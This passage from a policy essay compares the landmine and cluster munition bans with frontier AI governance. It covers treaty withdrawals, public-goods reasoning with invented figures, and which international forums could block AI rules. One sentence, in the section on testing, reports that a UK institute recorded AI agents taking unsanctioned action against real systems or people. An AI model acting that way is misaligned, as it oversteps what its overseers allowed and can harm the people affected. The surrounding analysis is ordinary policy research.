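American policy on landmines has changed with the presidency. According to the Monitor, the United States stopped being a producer in 2014, became one again in 2020 after President Trump lifted the ban on production, and stopped again in June 2022 under President Biden. Under Biden's policy, the United States promised not to help anyone do what the Ottawa treaty prohibits, except on the Korean peninsula. It thus adopted the treaty's standard without being a party, with one of the exceptions it had failed to obtain in Oslo in 1997.

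The same administration announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, against its own policy and after 32 years without exports.

Cluster munitions followed a similar course. In July 2008, weeks after governments adopted the ban in Dublin, the Pentagon said that from 2019 it would use only types that leave no more than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. In 2017 it dropped the deadline. Particle.news' *New Monitor Report Finds Over 1,200 Civilian Casualties From Cluster Munitions* counts at least seven American transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. After the first, Britain's prime minister said that his country had signed the ban and discourages use of the weapons, as Article 21 requires, but the transfers continued.

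Israel said in 2020 that its last known maker of cluster munitions had stopped producing them, but in September 2025 Israel signed a three-year contract to supply them to the United States, according to Handicap International (2026). In August 2026 the State Department notified Congress of a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions. The National (2026) reported allegations that Israel has used the weapons in Lebanon and Palestine since 2023, and that Israel or the United States used them in Iran in 2026. The monitors could not verify any of these allegations.

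The timing of the 2008 policy and the wording of the 2022 one are hard to explain without the treaties. But neither promise lasted a decade, the second lasted less than three years, and both weapons went to an ally that was short of ways to stop an invasion. Stigma probably restrains states outside the treaties in peacetime, when the weapon is worth little to them, but it is a weak restraint once they or their allies are fighting a large war.

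### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Five members have left the landmine treaty under the same pressure. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

| State | Treaty | Joined | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 2011 | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia | Landmines | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
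| Latvia | Landmines | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | Landmines | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Landmines | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Poland, the three Baltic states and Finland all blamed Russia. On 18 March 2025 the Polish and Baltic defence ministers said that security in their region had "fundamentally deteriorated" and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice". Two weeks later Finland's prime minister acknowledged that his country faced no immediate military threat, but wanted to prepare for changes more flexibly.

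The armed forces of Latvia, Estonia and Finland had recently said they could do without mines. In January 2024, Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawing from the Ottawa Convention. Their commander argued that mines do little against mechanised infantry, that other weapons work better, and that someone has to watch a minefield day and night. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that there was currently no need to leave the convention, and in 2022 the Finnish forces had not considered mines a critical capability.

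Some of these judgements may really have changed as the war in Ukraine went on, and Finland did not publish the review it completed in March 2025. But three months is a short time for Estonia's military needs to change so much. Each government probably also wanted to send Moscow a signal, and to avoid being the only country on the border still bound by a rule Russia ignores. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have since said they intend to produce mines.

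Cluster Munition Coalition (2025) quotes its director, Tamar Gabelnick, who thinks Lithuania's first exit, from the cluster munitions treaty, helped to cause the others and warns of a wider domino effect. The ministers made their joint statement 12 days after that exit, which fits her view, but a shared fear of Russia would have produced the same order of events. No other state has left the cluster munitions treaty, but Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Poland never joined it.

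The withdrawal clause, which keeps a state bound if it is at war when its notice period ends, may have led the withdrawing states to leave sooner. The negotiators meant it to stop states from abandoning the ban when it matters most, but it also gives a government that fears invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not withdraw from the treaty as its neighbours did, because it was already at war. Instead, on 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation until the war with Russia ends.

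The bill accompanying the decision relied on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows a state to suspend a treaty after a "fundamental change of circumstances". Ukraine argued that when it joined, it was relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

ICBL-CMC replies that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules this argument out during armed conflict. That seems too strong, since the article only leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects a treaty. The better objection is that the landmine treaty applies "under any circumstances", permits no reservations, and keeps a state at war from withdrawing. Its drafters therefore foresaw war, even if Ukraine did not foresee this one. Canada and the UN have also said that the treaty does not allow suspension.

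The legal answer has had little practical effect. The other parties cannot force Ukraine to comply, and few would want to punish a country under invasion. At least 22 of those parties voiced concern about the five withdrawals, but ICBL-CMC called the overall reaction "relatively muted".

### Rules made without a threatening neighbour

Of the six NATO members bordering Russia, only Norway is still in the landmine treaty. The five that left had joined between 2003 and 2012, when few people in their capitals expected a Russian invasion. Russia never joined, so these governments had given up a defensive weapon without getting anything in return from the neighbour they might have used it against.

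Greece and Türkiye, old rivals with a heavily mined border, deposited their papers with the UN together in September 2003, so neither had to trust the other to follow. Both are still parties. Two neighbours can arrange this even when a treaty does not require it, but only if both are willing to join.

The negotiators could also have made the ban conditional. Many states joined the 1925 protocol against poison gas on the understanding that they could use gas if it was used against them. A similar right might have kept Finland in the landmine treaty, but it would have given every party a reason to keep a stockpile, and it's doubtful that 94 states would have destroyed theirs.

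The losses are also concentrated among countries that fear Russia, which had no part in making the rule. Five parties have left, out of a total of 167 that includes Lebanon, a recent joiner. The rule has held fairly well almost everywhere else.

### The weak rule that the powers joined

The alternative to the Ottawa treaty was the CCW's amended mine protocol of 1996, which China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States joined. Cuba and Uzbekistan accepted only the original protocol of 1980, while Iran, North Korea and Syria accepted neither protocol nor the Ottawa treaty.

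Under the amended protocol, armies may scatter antipersonnel mines from the air or by artillery only if at least 90 per cent destroy themselves within 30 days. The mines must also have a back-up that disables those that fail to self-destruct, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The standard would prevent much of the harm if armies followed it, because mines that stop working within a month do not injure people years later.

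The protocol had some influence on mine design. While Russia's parliament was considering it in 2004, the defence minister said the country had spent or would spend 3.33 billion roubles, then about $116 million, on new munitions that included alternatives to antipersonnel mines. Russia's POM-3 mine, first shown in 2021, has a self-destruct device. The artillery-delivered mines that the United States sent to Ukraine also have one, although the United States was already using such devices before they were required.

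The protocol did not restrain Russia in Ukraine. ICBL-CMC lists at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine that Russian forces have used there, and most have no self-destruct device. They include the PMN-4, which Russian engineers have dropped from drones. Human Rights Watch verified footage of drones scattering mines in residential parts of Kherson, which would break the protocol regardless of the mines' design. Ukraine is also a party, and the volunteers printing mines for its army boasted that theirs had no self-destruct mechanism.

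The protocol also allows extensive mine use. India and Pakistan had both joined it before they mined their border in 2001 and 2002, in one of the largest mine-laying operations in decades.

The weak rule brought in the major powers, but it required no state to give up its mines and did not prevent the worst use of them by one of those powers. The strong rule has not prevented that use either, but it led 94 states to destroy their stockpiles. I think the strong rule was clearly better for landmines, though the choice might be closer for a weapon held almost entirely by the major powers, because smaller states would have nothing to destroy.

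States could join both the landmine treaty and the CCW's amended mine protocol. All five that left the landmine treaty are still parties to the protocol, so its limits apply to any mines they lay. No similar protocol covers cluster munitions, because supporters of the ban blocked the CCW's weaker draft in 2011. Lithuania is now outside the ban, and only the general laws of war limit its use of them. Judging by Russia's record under the mine protocol, the 2011 draft would have spared few people in Ukraine, but it would have given Lithuania a lower standard to fall back on.

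## Which AI rules need the leading AI states and which do not

The landmine treaty achieved a good deal without the major military powers because dozens of other governments had mines to destroy. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, comes almost entirely from American and Chinese developers. A government choosing where to negotiate a rule should first ask what the rule would achieve without the strongest developers. If it would achieve nothing without them, leaving a blocked forum gains nothing unless doing so brings them in later.

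### Goods that add up and goods that fail at the weakest link

A global public good benefits people in every country, whoever pays for it, so each government is tempted to let others pay. In *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett groups these goods by how many countries must contribute. Anomaly's (2009) review of the book gives examples of each type.

One capable country can supply a "single best effort" good, such as a system for deflecting an asteroid. An "aggregate effort" good depends on the sum of countries' contributions. Every country that cuts its greenhouse gas emissions slows climate change a little, and it hardly matters if a country as small as Monaco does nothing. A "weakest link" good, such as polio eradication, needs every country, because the disease can spread again from the last place where it survives.

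A limit on training frontier AI models may fail if any state that could train such a model stays out. Few states could, so the limit does not need countries such as Monaco to join.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose ten states have frontier computing capacity, the chips that train and run the most capable models. Two of them hold 80% of it and the other eight hold 20%. A treaty has a 10% chance of agreement in a consensus forum with all ten, and an 80% chance if the eight negotiate alone. A treaty's expected coverage is its chance of agreement multiplied by the share of capacity it would cover.

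| | Chance of agreement | Capacity covered | Expected coverage if effects add up | Expected coverage if one capable outsider defeats the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten, by consensus | 10% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| The eight alone | 80% | 20% | 16% | 0% |

If each state's compliance adds to a rule's benefits, the eight should leave the forum unless they think it has more than a 16% chance of success. If a single state outside the rule can defeat it, they should stay, even though the forum will probably fail.

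The eight could also sign their own treaty and keep negotiating in the forum. If the forum's chance of agreement stays at 10%, expected coverage for a rule whose benefits add up state by state rises to 24.4%. That combines a 10% chance of full coverage with a 90% chance of 16% coverage. Even if the separate treaty ended any chance of agreement in the forum, the eight would still cover 16%.

For a weakest-link rule, the separate treaty matters only through its effect on the two large states. The eight could lower the forum's chance of success from 10% to 5% if their treaty irritates those two states, or raise it to 20% if it shames them into bargaining.

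### Sorting the proposals

The main proposals for frontier AI differ in how much of their value would survive without the United States and China.

| Proposal | How efforts combine | What remains without the US and China | Whose consent it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training or capability | Weakest link among capable developers | Little, possibly less than nothing | Every state that could train at the frontier |
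| Red lines on use | Add up, for most uses | Protection in the states that join | Each state that joins |
| Outside testing | Best effort | Tests of released models | The developers, for access before release |
| Incident reports | Add up | Reports of harm in use, but few from inside the developers | Governments that regulate the developers |
| Scientific assessment | Best effort | Nearly everything | The scientists and governments taking part |

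#### Limits on training or capability

Ebo and Prizeman argue that limits on possessing nuclear weapons need the consent of the states that hold them in a way that humanitarian norms do not. They also point out that every state has conventional weapons, so talks about those weapons lack the division between haves and have-nots found in nuclear talks. AI is like conventional weapons in that almost any state can use it, but very few states can build frontier systems, so a limit on training resembles a limit on possessing nuclear weapons.

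People who draft such limits generally assume that the leading states take part. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a governing council with the United States and China as its first members. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how a cap on the computing power used in training might end, assuming that China and all NATO members have signed.

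Even then, Finke thinks a typical reason for withdrawal would be that a lagging non-signatory had acquired enough chips for a training run at the limit. He recommends a notice period of four months, compared with six in the landmine treaty. Four months is about how long the fastest builder has needed to put up a frontier data centre.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction, makes the strongest weakest-link claim. It argues that a single reckless project outside the agreement could undo everyone else's restraint, and that when only some states join, cautious developers slow down while reckless ones race ahead. On that view, the eight in the example would end up with less than zero.

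Someone who thinks any project might cause a catastrophe by accident would disagree. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the leading project in each of the two large states has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, each of the eight smaller projects has a 1% chance, and the accidents are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 25%. A treaty that stops the eight smaller projects would lower it to 19%, removing about a quarter of the risk.

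Many real cases lie between these two views. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) uses the term "weaker-link" for goods to which the smallest contribution matters most but larger ones still add something. A government that wants to limit training should decide which view of the harm it holds before choosing where to negotiate.

#### Red lines on use

A red line can forbid people to use AI for something, or it can limit capability by forbidding developers to build a system that can do it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI rules of the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Prohibitions in those rules address uses nearly four times as often as capabilities.

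Schwab and colleagues see this as a weakness because enforcement has to wait until someone misuses a system. But a government can enforce a ban on use against its own police, army and companies without the agreement of the United States or China. About four in five people live outside those two countries, so the two account for the smaller share of coverage if it is measured by people protected instead of chips.

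Anomaly disputes Barrett's claim that human rights are a global public good, arguing that the benefits go mainly to the people whose rights a government protects. If Anomaly is right, a state that bans AI surveillance of its citizens need not worry much about free-riders, since its own citizens get most of the benefit.

Some uses of AI cause harm that crosses borders. A ban on using AI to design a pathogen, for example, fails if one person anywhere succeeds. National bans on some other uses work only partly when the model comes from abroad. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer largely determines whether a model can produce it, but people can generate it wherever the model is available. States that join such a ban can punish users, but they need the developer's help to remove the model's ability to produce it.

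#### Testing, incident reports and scientific assessment

Testing is close to a single-best-effort public good, because one competent institute can supply a result that every government can use. Britain hosts no frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' definition, yet in ten evaluation runs its AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

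Anyone can test a model that is on sale. Testing it before release, or inspecting its inner workings, requires the developer's permission or a law that binds the developer. Of the twenty jurisdictions, only the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated, and almost none of the evaluation bodies have the power to act on their findings. A testing agreement without the United States could still produce warnings, but it would depend on American companies to give testers early access and fix the problems they find.

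Each incident report adds useful information, even if other states send none. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that the usefulness of shared evaluation and reporting depends on whether it covers the actors relevant to the hazard. A network of smaller states would hear about fraud and faulty products, but rarely about a model that misbehaved inside an American company before release. The network may not need the federal government's consent to learn about such cases. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, already covers "critical safety incidents", so the network could try to obtain reports through California.

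Scientific assessment needs agreement from the fewest states, because scientists can assess published evidence without permission from a state that wants to block them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that 29 governments back the International AI Safety Report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. The main obstacle for scientists is that companies keep much of the evidence about their own models private.

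### How frontier AI differs from landmines

Supporters of a treaty outside the UN often cite the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Each state's compliance with those bans' rules on use and destruction mostly helps on its own, since a field without mines is safer whatever happens elsewhere. Four differences make it harder to repeat that success with limits on frontier AI.

The first is concentration. More than 50 states once made antipersonnel mines, but according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, which is close to the split in the invented example. Frontier training is even more concentrated. Poleg charted Epoch AI's model database in August 2026 and found that the two countries account for nearly all the computing power used for it. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere train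 general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues place both below the frontier threshold in California's law.

If the eight states in the example held 5% of capacity instead of 20%, acting alone would give them an expected coverage of only 4%, and they would do better in the forum even if effects added up. Cluster munitions are a closer parallel to AI than landmines because several of the largest holders stayed out of the treaty, but its members still had large stocks of their own to destroy.

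A limit on training would need China as well as the United States, even though China has less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But Finke puts China's best models only about seven months behind the American ones, so a limit that bound only the United States would soon lose its effect.

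A weakest-link AI rule is also harder to verify. The landmine treaty relies mainly on annual reports and dialogue between its members, partly because a member that cheats harms the people near its mines but doesn't undo clearance elsewhere. Under a weakest-link rule, one hidden training run could defeat the rule's purpose, so members would need much stronger assurance that others were complying. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre, but they can't easily tell what its chips are computing.

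They can't easily count the chips either. Epoch AI estimates that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 were equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. A treaty that limited training would have to work better than American export controls have.

Landmines also had visible victims, whom campaigners could bring to the negotiations. The AI Incident Database, a public record of reported harms, lists 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 in 2024, but limits on training are meant to prevent catastrophes that haven't happened. Chatham House (2026) argues that current AI politics make coordination "close to impossible", and advises states and companies to prepare to act after a crisis. That advice is sensible for harms that a society can recover from, but it fails for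 extinction because nobody would be left to negotiate.

Finally, governments that signed the landmine treaty could destroy their own armies' stocks, whereas private companies own most frontier computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) reports that the five companies are expected to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it in AI infrastructure. Companies with that much at stake will lobby against limits, much as energy firms, in Anomaly's account, helped keep the United States and Australia out of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change.

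Private ownership also gives other governments leverage over developers, because the companies want to sell abroad. Mine manufacturers sold to armies, so they had no foreign consumers to lose.

### When the smaller states control something the leaders need

Suppose the eight states in the example make a machine that is essential for building new AI chips, and they threaten to sell it only to states that join their treaty. A treaty with this threat is harder to agree on than an ordinary one, so the chance that the eight agree drops from 80% to 50%. If they do agree, there is a 30% chance that both large states give in and join.

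| Chance that both large states give in | Expected coverage if effects add up | Expected coverage if one capable outsider defeats the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 16% | 0% |
| 5% | 12% | 2.5% |
| 15% | 16% | 7.5% |
| 30% | 22% | 15% |

For a weakest-link rule, the threat beats the forum's 10% if the two large states give in more than 20% of the time. When effects add up, a threat with less than a 15% chance of working leaves the eight worse off than making no threat, because they lose members. These figures still overstate the threat's value, because they are based on the assumption that the eight keep their treaty if the threat fails and suffer no retaliation.

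#### The case that pressure can work

The best precedent for preventing free-riding is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members imposed trade sanctions on countries that stayed out, and these sanctions hurt more as more countries joined. The Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, set emissions limits for only 38 wealthy countries, so the other 150 or so could free-ride.

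Anomaly agrees that the sanctions mattered but adds that the ozone-depleting chemicals had fairly cheap substitutes, while cleaner energy cost much more. The United States, a leading producer of the chemicals, also supported the Montreal Protocol. Neither condition holds for a limit on frontier training.

The supply chain for AI chips is narrow. According to MIRI, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the smallest circuits, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the processors, and SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the market for the fast memory that the processors need. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI computing power could be about 1% of Nvidia's by 2028.

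But MIRI wants the United States and China inside its coalition from early on, and would use the bottlenecks against the remaining outsiders. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) likewise proposes an agreement under which only states with certified AI regulation could import advanced chips. That gives smaller states a reason to join, but it relies on the United States and its chip export controls.

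Forethought, a research group, discusses how the states that make chips and chip equipment could pressure Washington by threatening to sell to China instead. It admits that this is far outside what governments would now consider, but thinks that could change as they recognize AI's importance. The threat is meant to secure access to American models, which is an easier demand to meet than a halt to training. A ban on equipment sales would also work slowly, because developers could keep using the chips they already have.

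Market access is the more practical lever. Brookings observes that the European market has changed the behaviour of large American technology companies. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement over whether it can also change their models. Some argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and only add paperwork in Europe. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, and customising a model for each market is expensive, so a company that signs the code will probably follow it everywhere. Market access is therefore most promising for duties such as testing, which a developer can accept without giving up its lead.

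#### The case that pressure weakens its members

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that smaller states can't steer American developers and harm themselves by trying. If European rules become burdensome, he expects the companies to enlist the US government to oppose them. He writes that using the chip supply chain as a weapon would be "economically suicidal", and that any member of a coalition attempting it could profit by defecting. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that these countries should compete to make good use of frontier AI in their governments and economies.

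Recent events support his view of the danger of retaliation. In June 2026 an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not check nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until Washington lifted the controls. Brookings expects that even a modest joint effort by middle powers could prompt American threats over chips, cloud services or military ties.

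Washington also offers a rival pact on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, which it launched in December 2025 and which has 24 signatories, including the EU, Japan and South Korea. Under a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026, signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with American ones. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, reported that the Dutch trade minister signed up in the same week that his government was lobbying against a bill to let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China. The Dutch government, which has the strongest single source of leverage, was thus using its influence to protect ASML's exports.

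Leicht's argument against trying to force the United States to limit training is convincing. It is much weaker against rules that mainly protect the states that adopt them, and he himself wants smaller states to work on how people use AI and on resilience to misuse. He also doubts that Europe's transparency rules add much to California's law. But California can repeal its law without Europe's consent, so Europe's rules are worth some effort as a second source of information.

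A coalition that wants to apply pressure should avoid giving each member a veto. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* warns that a coalition with vetoes moves only as fast as its least ambitious member, and that Washington gains leverage by pressing governments one at a time. Under a voting rule, Washington would have to win over more than one government to block action. But the other members could not force the Dutch government to stop ASML's exports by voting, so the Netherlands would have a veto over that threat under any rules.

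## The venues open to a frontier AI agreement, and who can block each

A new coalition can write its own voting rules, but most forums where governments now discuss AI already have theirs. A government that takes a proposal to one of these forums accepts its rules, including any veto.

### The UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies and defined their powers in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess existing research and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and campaign groups together for up to two days a year. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

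No state can block the outcome of such a session, because the two co-chairs write a summary that nobody has to agree to. The second session, in New York in May 2027, is easier to block because its co-chairs have to consult governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The resolution does not specify how governments should agree. They will most likely seek consensus, which would let a single state stop or weaken the text.

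The resolution limits both bodies to non-military uses of AI. Negotiators spelled out this limit only in the third revision of the draft, in June 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. A state that wanted to block discussion could argue that the most serious risks fall outside the bodies' mandates, because models that can find security flaws or help design a pathogen have military as well as civilian uses.

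The Dialogue will probably lapse if the General Assembly does nothing, so opponents may not need to vote against it. Its mandate covers only one more session, as participants pointed out at a meeting summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The Assembly may extend the mandate when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, its 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Tanner and colleagues place this review in May 2027, but under the resolution it falls in the Assembly's 82nd session, which opens in September 2027.

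The panel is harder to block. The United States opposed the list of members in February 2026, but the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay also voting against. Governments also have no right to approve the panel's reports, whereas they must agree line by line on the wording of the main summaries from the UN's climate panel. In return, the AI panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Its co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in the first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

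Delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to the co-chairs' summary (CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*). The United States took part at working level, and its speaker stressed AI adoption and economic growth. Companies and campaign groups can attend if they are accredited and register (Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*).

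In the consultations before the session, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with computing power, skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups ranked safety first. Many poorer countries sincerely want capacity-building most. But a government that quietly wants no safety rules can spend both days of the session talking about capacity-building, which nobody opposes.

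### A conference mandated by the General Assembly

The Assembly could instead convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the nuclear ban. No state could veto the mandate, so a silent beneficiary's best move is to support the conference and ask that it decide by consensus, citing inclusiveness.

The United States and China have both used the UN General Assembly for AI when the text required little of them. In 2024 each sponsored a resolution, the United States on safe and trustworthy AI and China on capacity-building, and both passed without a vote. Neither could veto an Assembly conference on frontier models, but either could stay away, as the nuclear-armed states did from the 2017 talks on banning nuclear weapons.

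The sponsors would probably need two-thirds of the votes, and most votes belong to countries that put capacity-building first. The sponsors would have to offer those countries something, such as shared regional pools of AI chips, and rich states would have to pay for it. Linking issues like this has paralysed the Conference on Disarmament, but it has a better chance of working here because many governments want the chips and few have a frontier developer to protect.

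The sponsors should also write the rules for observers into the mandate. If they copied the UN's cyber talks, any state could exclude a company or campaign group without giving a reason.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He urged governments to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). allAfrica (2026), which republished the UN's report, quotes him asking governments only to "begin discussions" on a framework. The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models.

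A day later Guterres told the Security Council that governments should use the Dialogue and the panel to agree on common baselines for frontier AI (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Neither body has a mandate to do that. GDN Online reported that the first Dialogue was not intended to produce a treaty, and the second will last two days and is meant to agree on priority areas. A secretary-general cannot issue a negotiating mandate himself, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

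His deadline can still be useful if governments treat it as a timetable. In May 2027 they could try to get baselines for frontier AI named as a priority area. If one state refused, the others could cite that public failure when the Assembly reviews the Compact, and put a negotiating mandate to a vote there.

### The AI summits

Britain began a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The series has no membership or rules of procedure. The host sends the invitations, leads the drafting of a declaration and publishes the names of the governments that sign it. A state that refuses to sign cannot stop others from signing, but a host that wants an impressive list of signatories has a reason to remove any text a major power dislikes.

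About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, while the British government said the text was too vague on global governance and dealt too little with national security. Headlines presented both as refusals, although Britain wanted a more substantial text and the United States wanted less regulation.

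The declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026 had 88 signatories when India published it, counting both countries and international organisations. The United States and China both signed. The declaration relied on voluntary measures, so a country that silently benefits from the absence of binding rules could sign it without giving anything up. The American signature is poor evidence of support for rules, because in the same week Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science office, told the summit that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI".

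Companies have had unusually good access to the AI summits, and 16 of them signed their own safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. Campaign groups depend on the host's invitation. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. It made the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the EU were among the first to sign. China took no part in the negotiations, and neither did Russia, which the Council had expelled in 2022.

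Under the Council's statute, its Committee of Ministers can adopt a treaty with two-thirds of the votes cast, if these are also a majority of all members. But the drafting committee worked towards consensus and its members wanted the United States to join, so Washington had great influence over the text despite having no vote in the Committee of Ministers.

The United States first used that influence on procedure. In January 2023 the drafting committee moved the writing of the text into a group open only to potential parties. Campaign groups, which had been observers in the committee, could still comment when a draft came back to the full meeting, but they could no longer follow the negotiations. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for the change because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to non-governmental participants.

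Diplomats find it easier to compromise in private, but campaigners now had to rely on leaks to learn which governments wanted the treaty to exempt private companies, one of the main points in dispute. The final text binds public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each party chooses between applying the convention's duties and taking other measures that serve the same purpose. A government that wanted light rules for its developers could let Washington argue for giving parties that choice.

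The Council of Europe's AI convention is poorly suited to regulating frontier models. It does not cover research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with people's rights, so most training runs fall outside it. Parties may also exempt activities that protect national security. An amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it, so any party can block one.

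Any party can also keep out a country that did not help draft the text, because such a country can join only by invitation, which requires the parties' unanimous consent. China is one example. The treaty needed only five ratifications to enter into force, three of them from Council members.

### The G7, the OECD and the G20

The G7 has no charter, and its leaders adopt texts by consensus, so any of the seven members can block a sentence. China is not a member. France invited the heads of leading AI companies to lunch with the leaders at the Évian summit in June 2026.

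Tanner and colleagues note that the leaders' texts from that summit, in June, did not mention the Hiroshima process, although G7 ministers had updated its reporting framework in May. Developers use the framework to describe their safety practices. Officials draft the leaders' texts in private, so an outsider cannot tell whether one government objected, several did, or none cared enough to include the process. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027 and will set the agenda.

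The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has a more useful rule. Article 6 of its founding convention requires "mutual agreement of all the Members" but allows dissociation, so a member that abstains does not block a decision, and the decision does not apply to it. A government such as the present American one could abstain and let others agree on a standard without accepting it, or it could vote no and block the standard.

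China is not a member of the OECD, but non-members can adhere to its recommendations, as Brazil did with the 2019 AI principles. Business and trade unions each have an official committee that advises the OECD. Most of the OECD's work takes place in closed committees, where a quiet opponent is hard to identify.

The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and also works by consensus. Britain chairs it in 2027 and wants to take international AI standards there, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Any of the three could block a text on standards, and the other two could then stay quiet.

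### Direct talks between the United States and China

In direct talks between the United States and China, only those two governments can block an agreement, and either can do so at any time by not turning up. They held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Other governments, companies and campaign groups do not take part and learn only what the two sides choose to release.

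If talks between Washington and Beijing fail, each government can blame the other, and nobody else is present to contradict it. A third country that does not want limits on AI can also hide its opposition by promising to accept them as soon as the two agree.

In 2026 China and the United States were also recruiting partners. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, while ten new partners joined the American pact, Pax Silica, in June. Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson (2026), in *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls*, quote the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, who heard the American president saying that "the only thing that matters is beating China".

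### A standalone process: the September call and the Paris Call

Governments have not started treaty talks on frontier AI outside existing forums, but two texts from the autumn of 2026 could lead to them. On 21 September Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries signed it, as did the president of the European Commission. The signatories come from every inhabited continent except South America, and include Kenya, Singapore and South Africa. The United States, China, France and Britain have not signed.

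The call asks companies to accept mandatory testing before release, and UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

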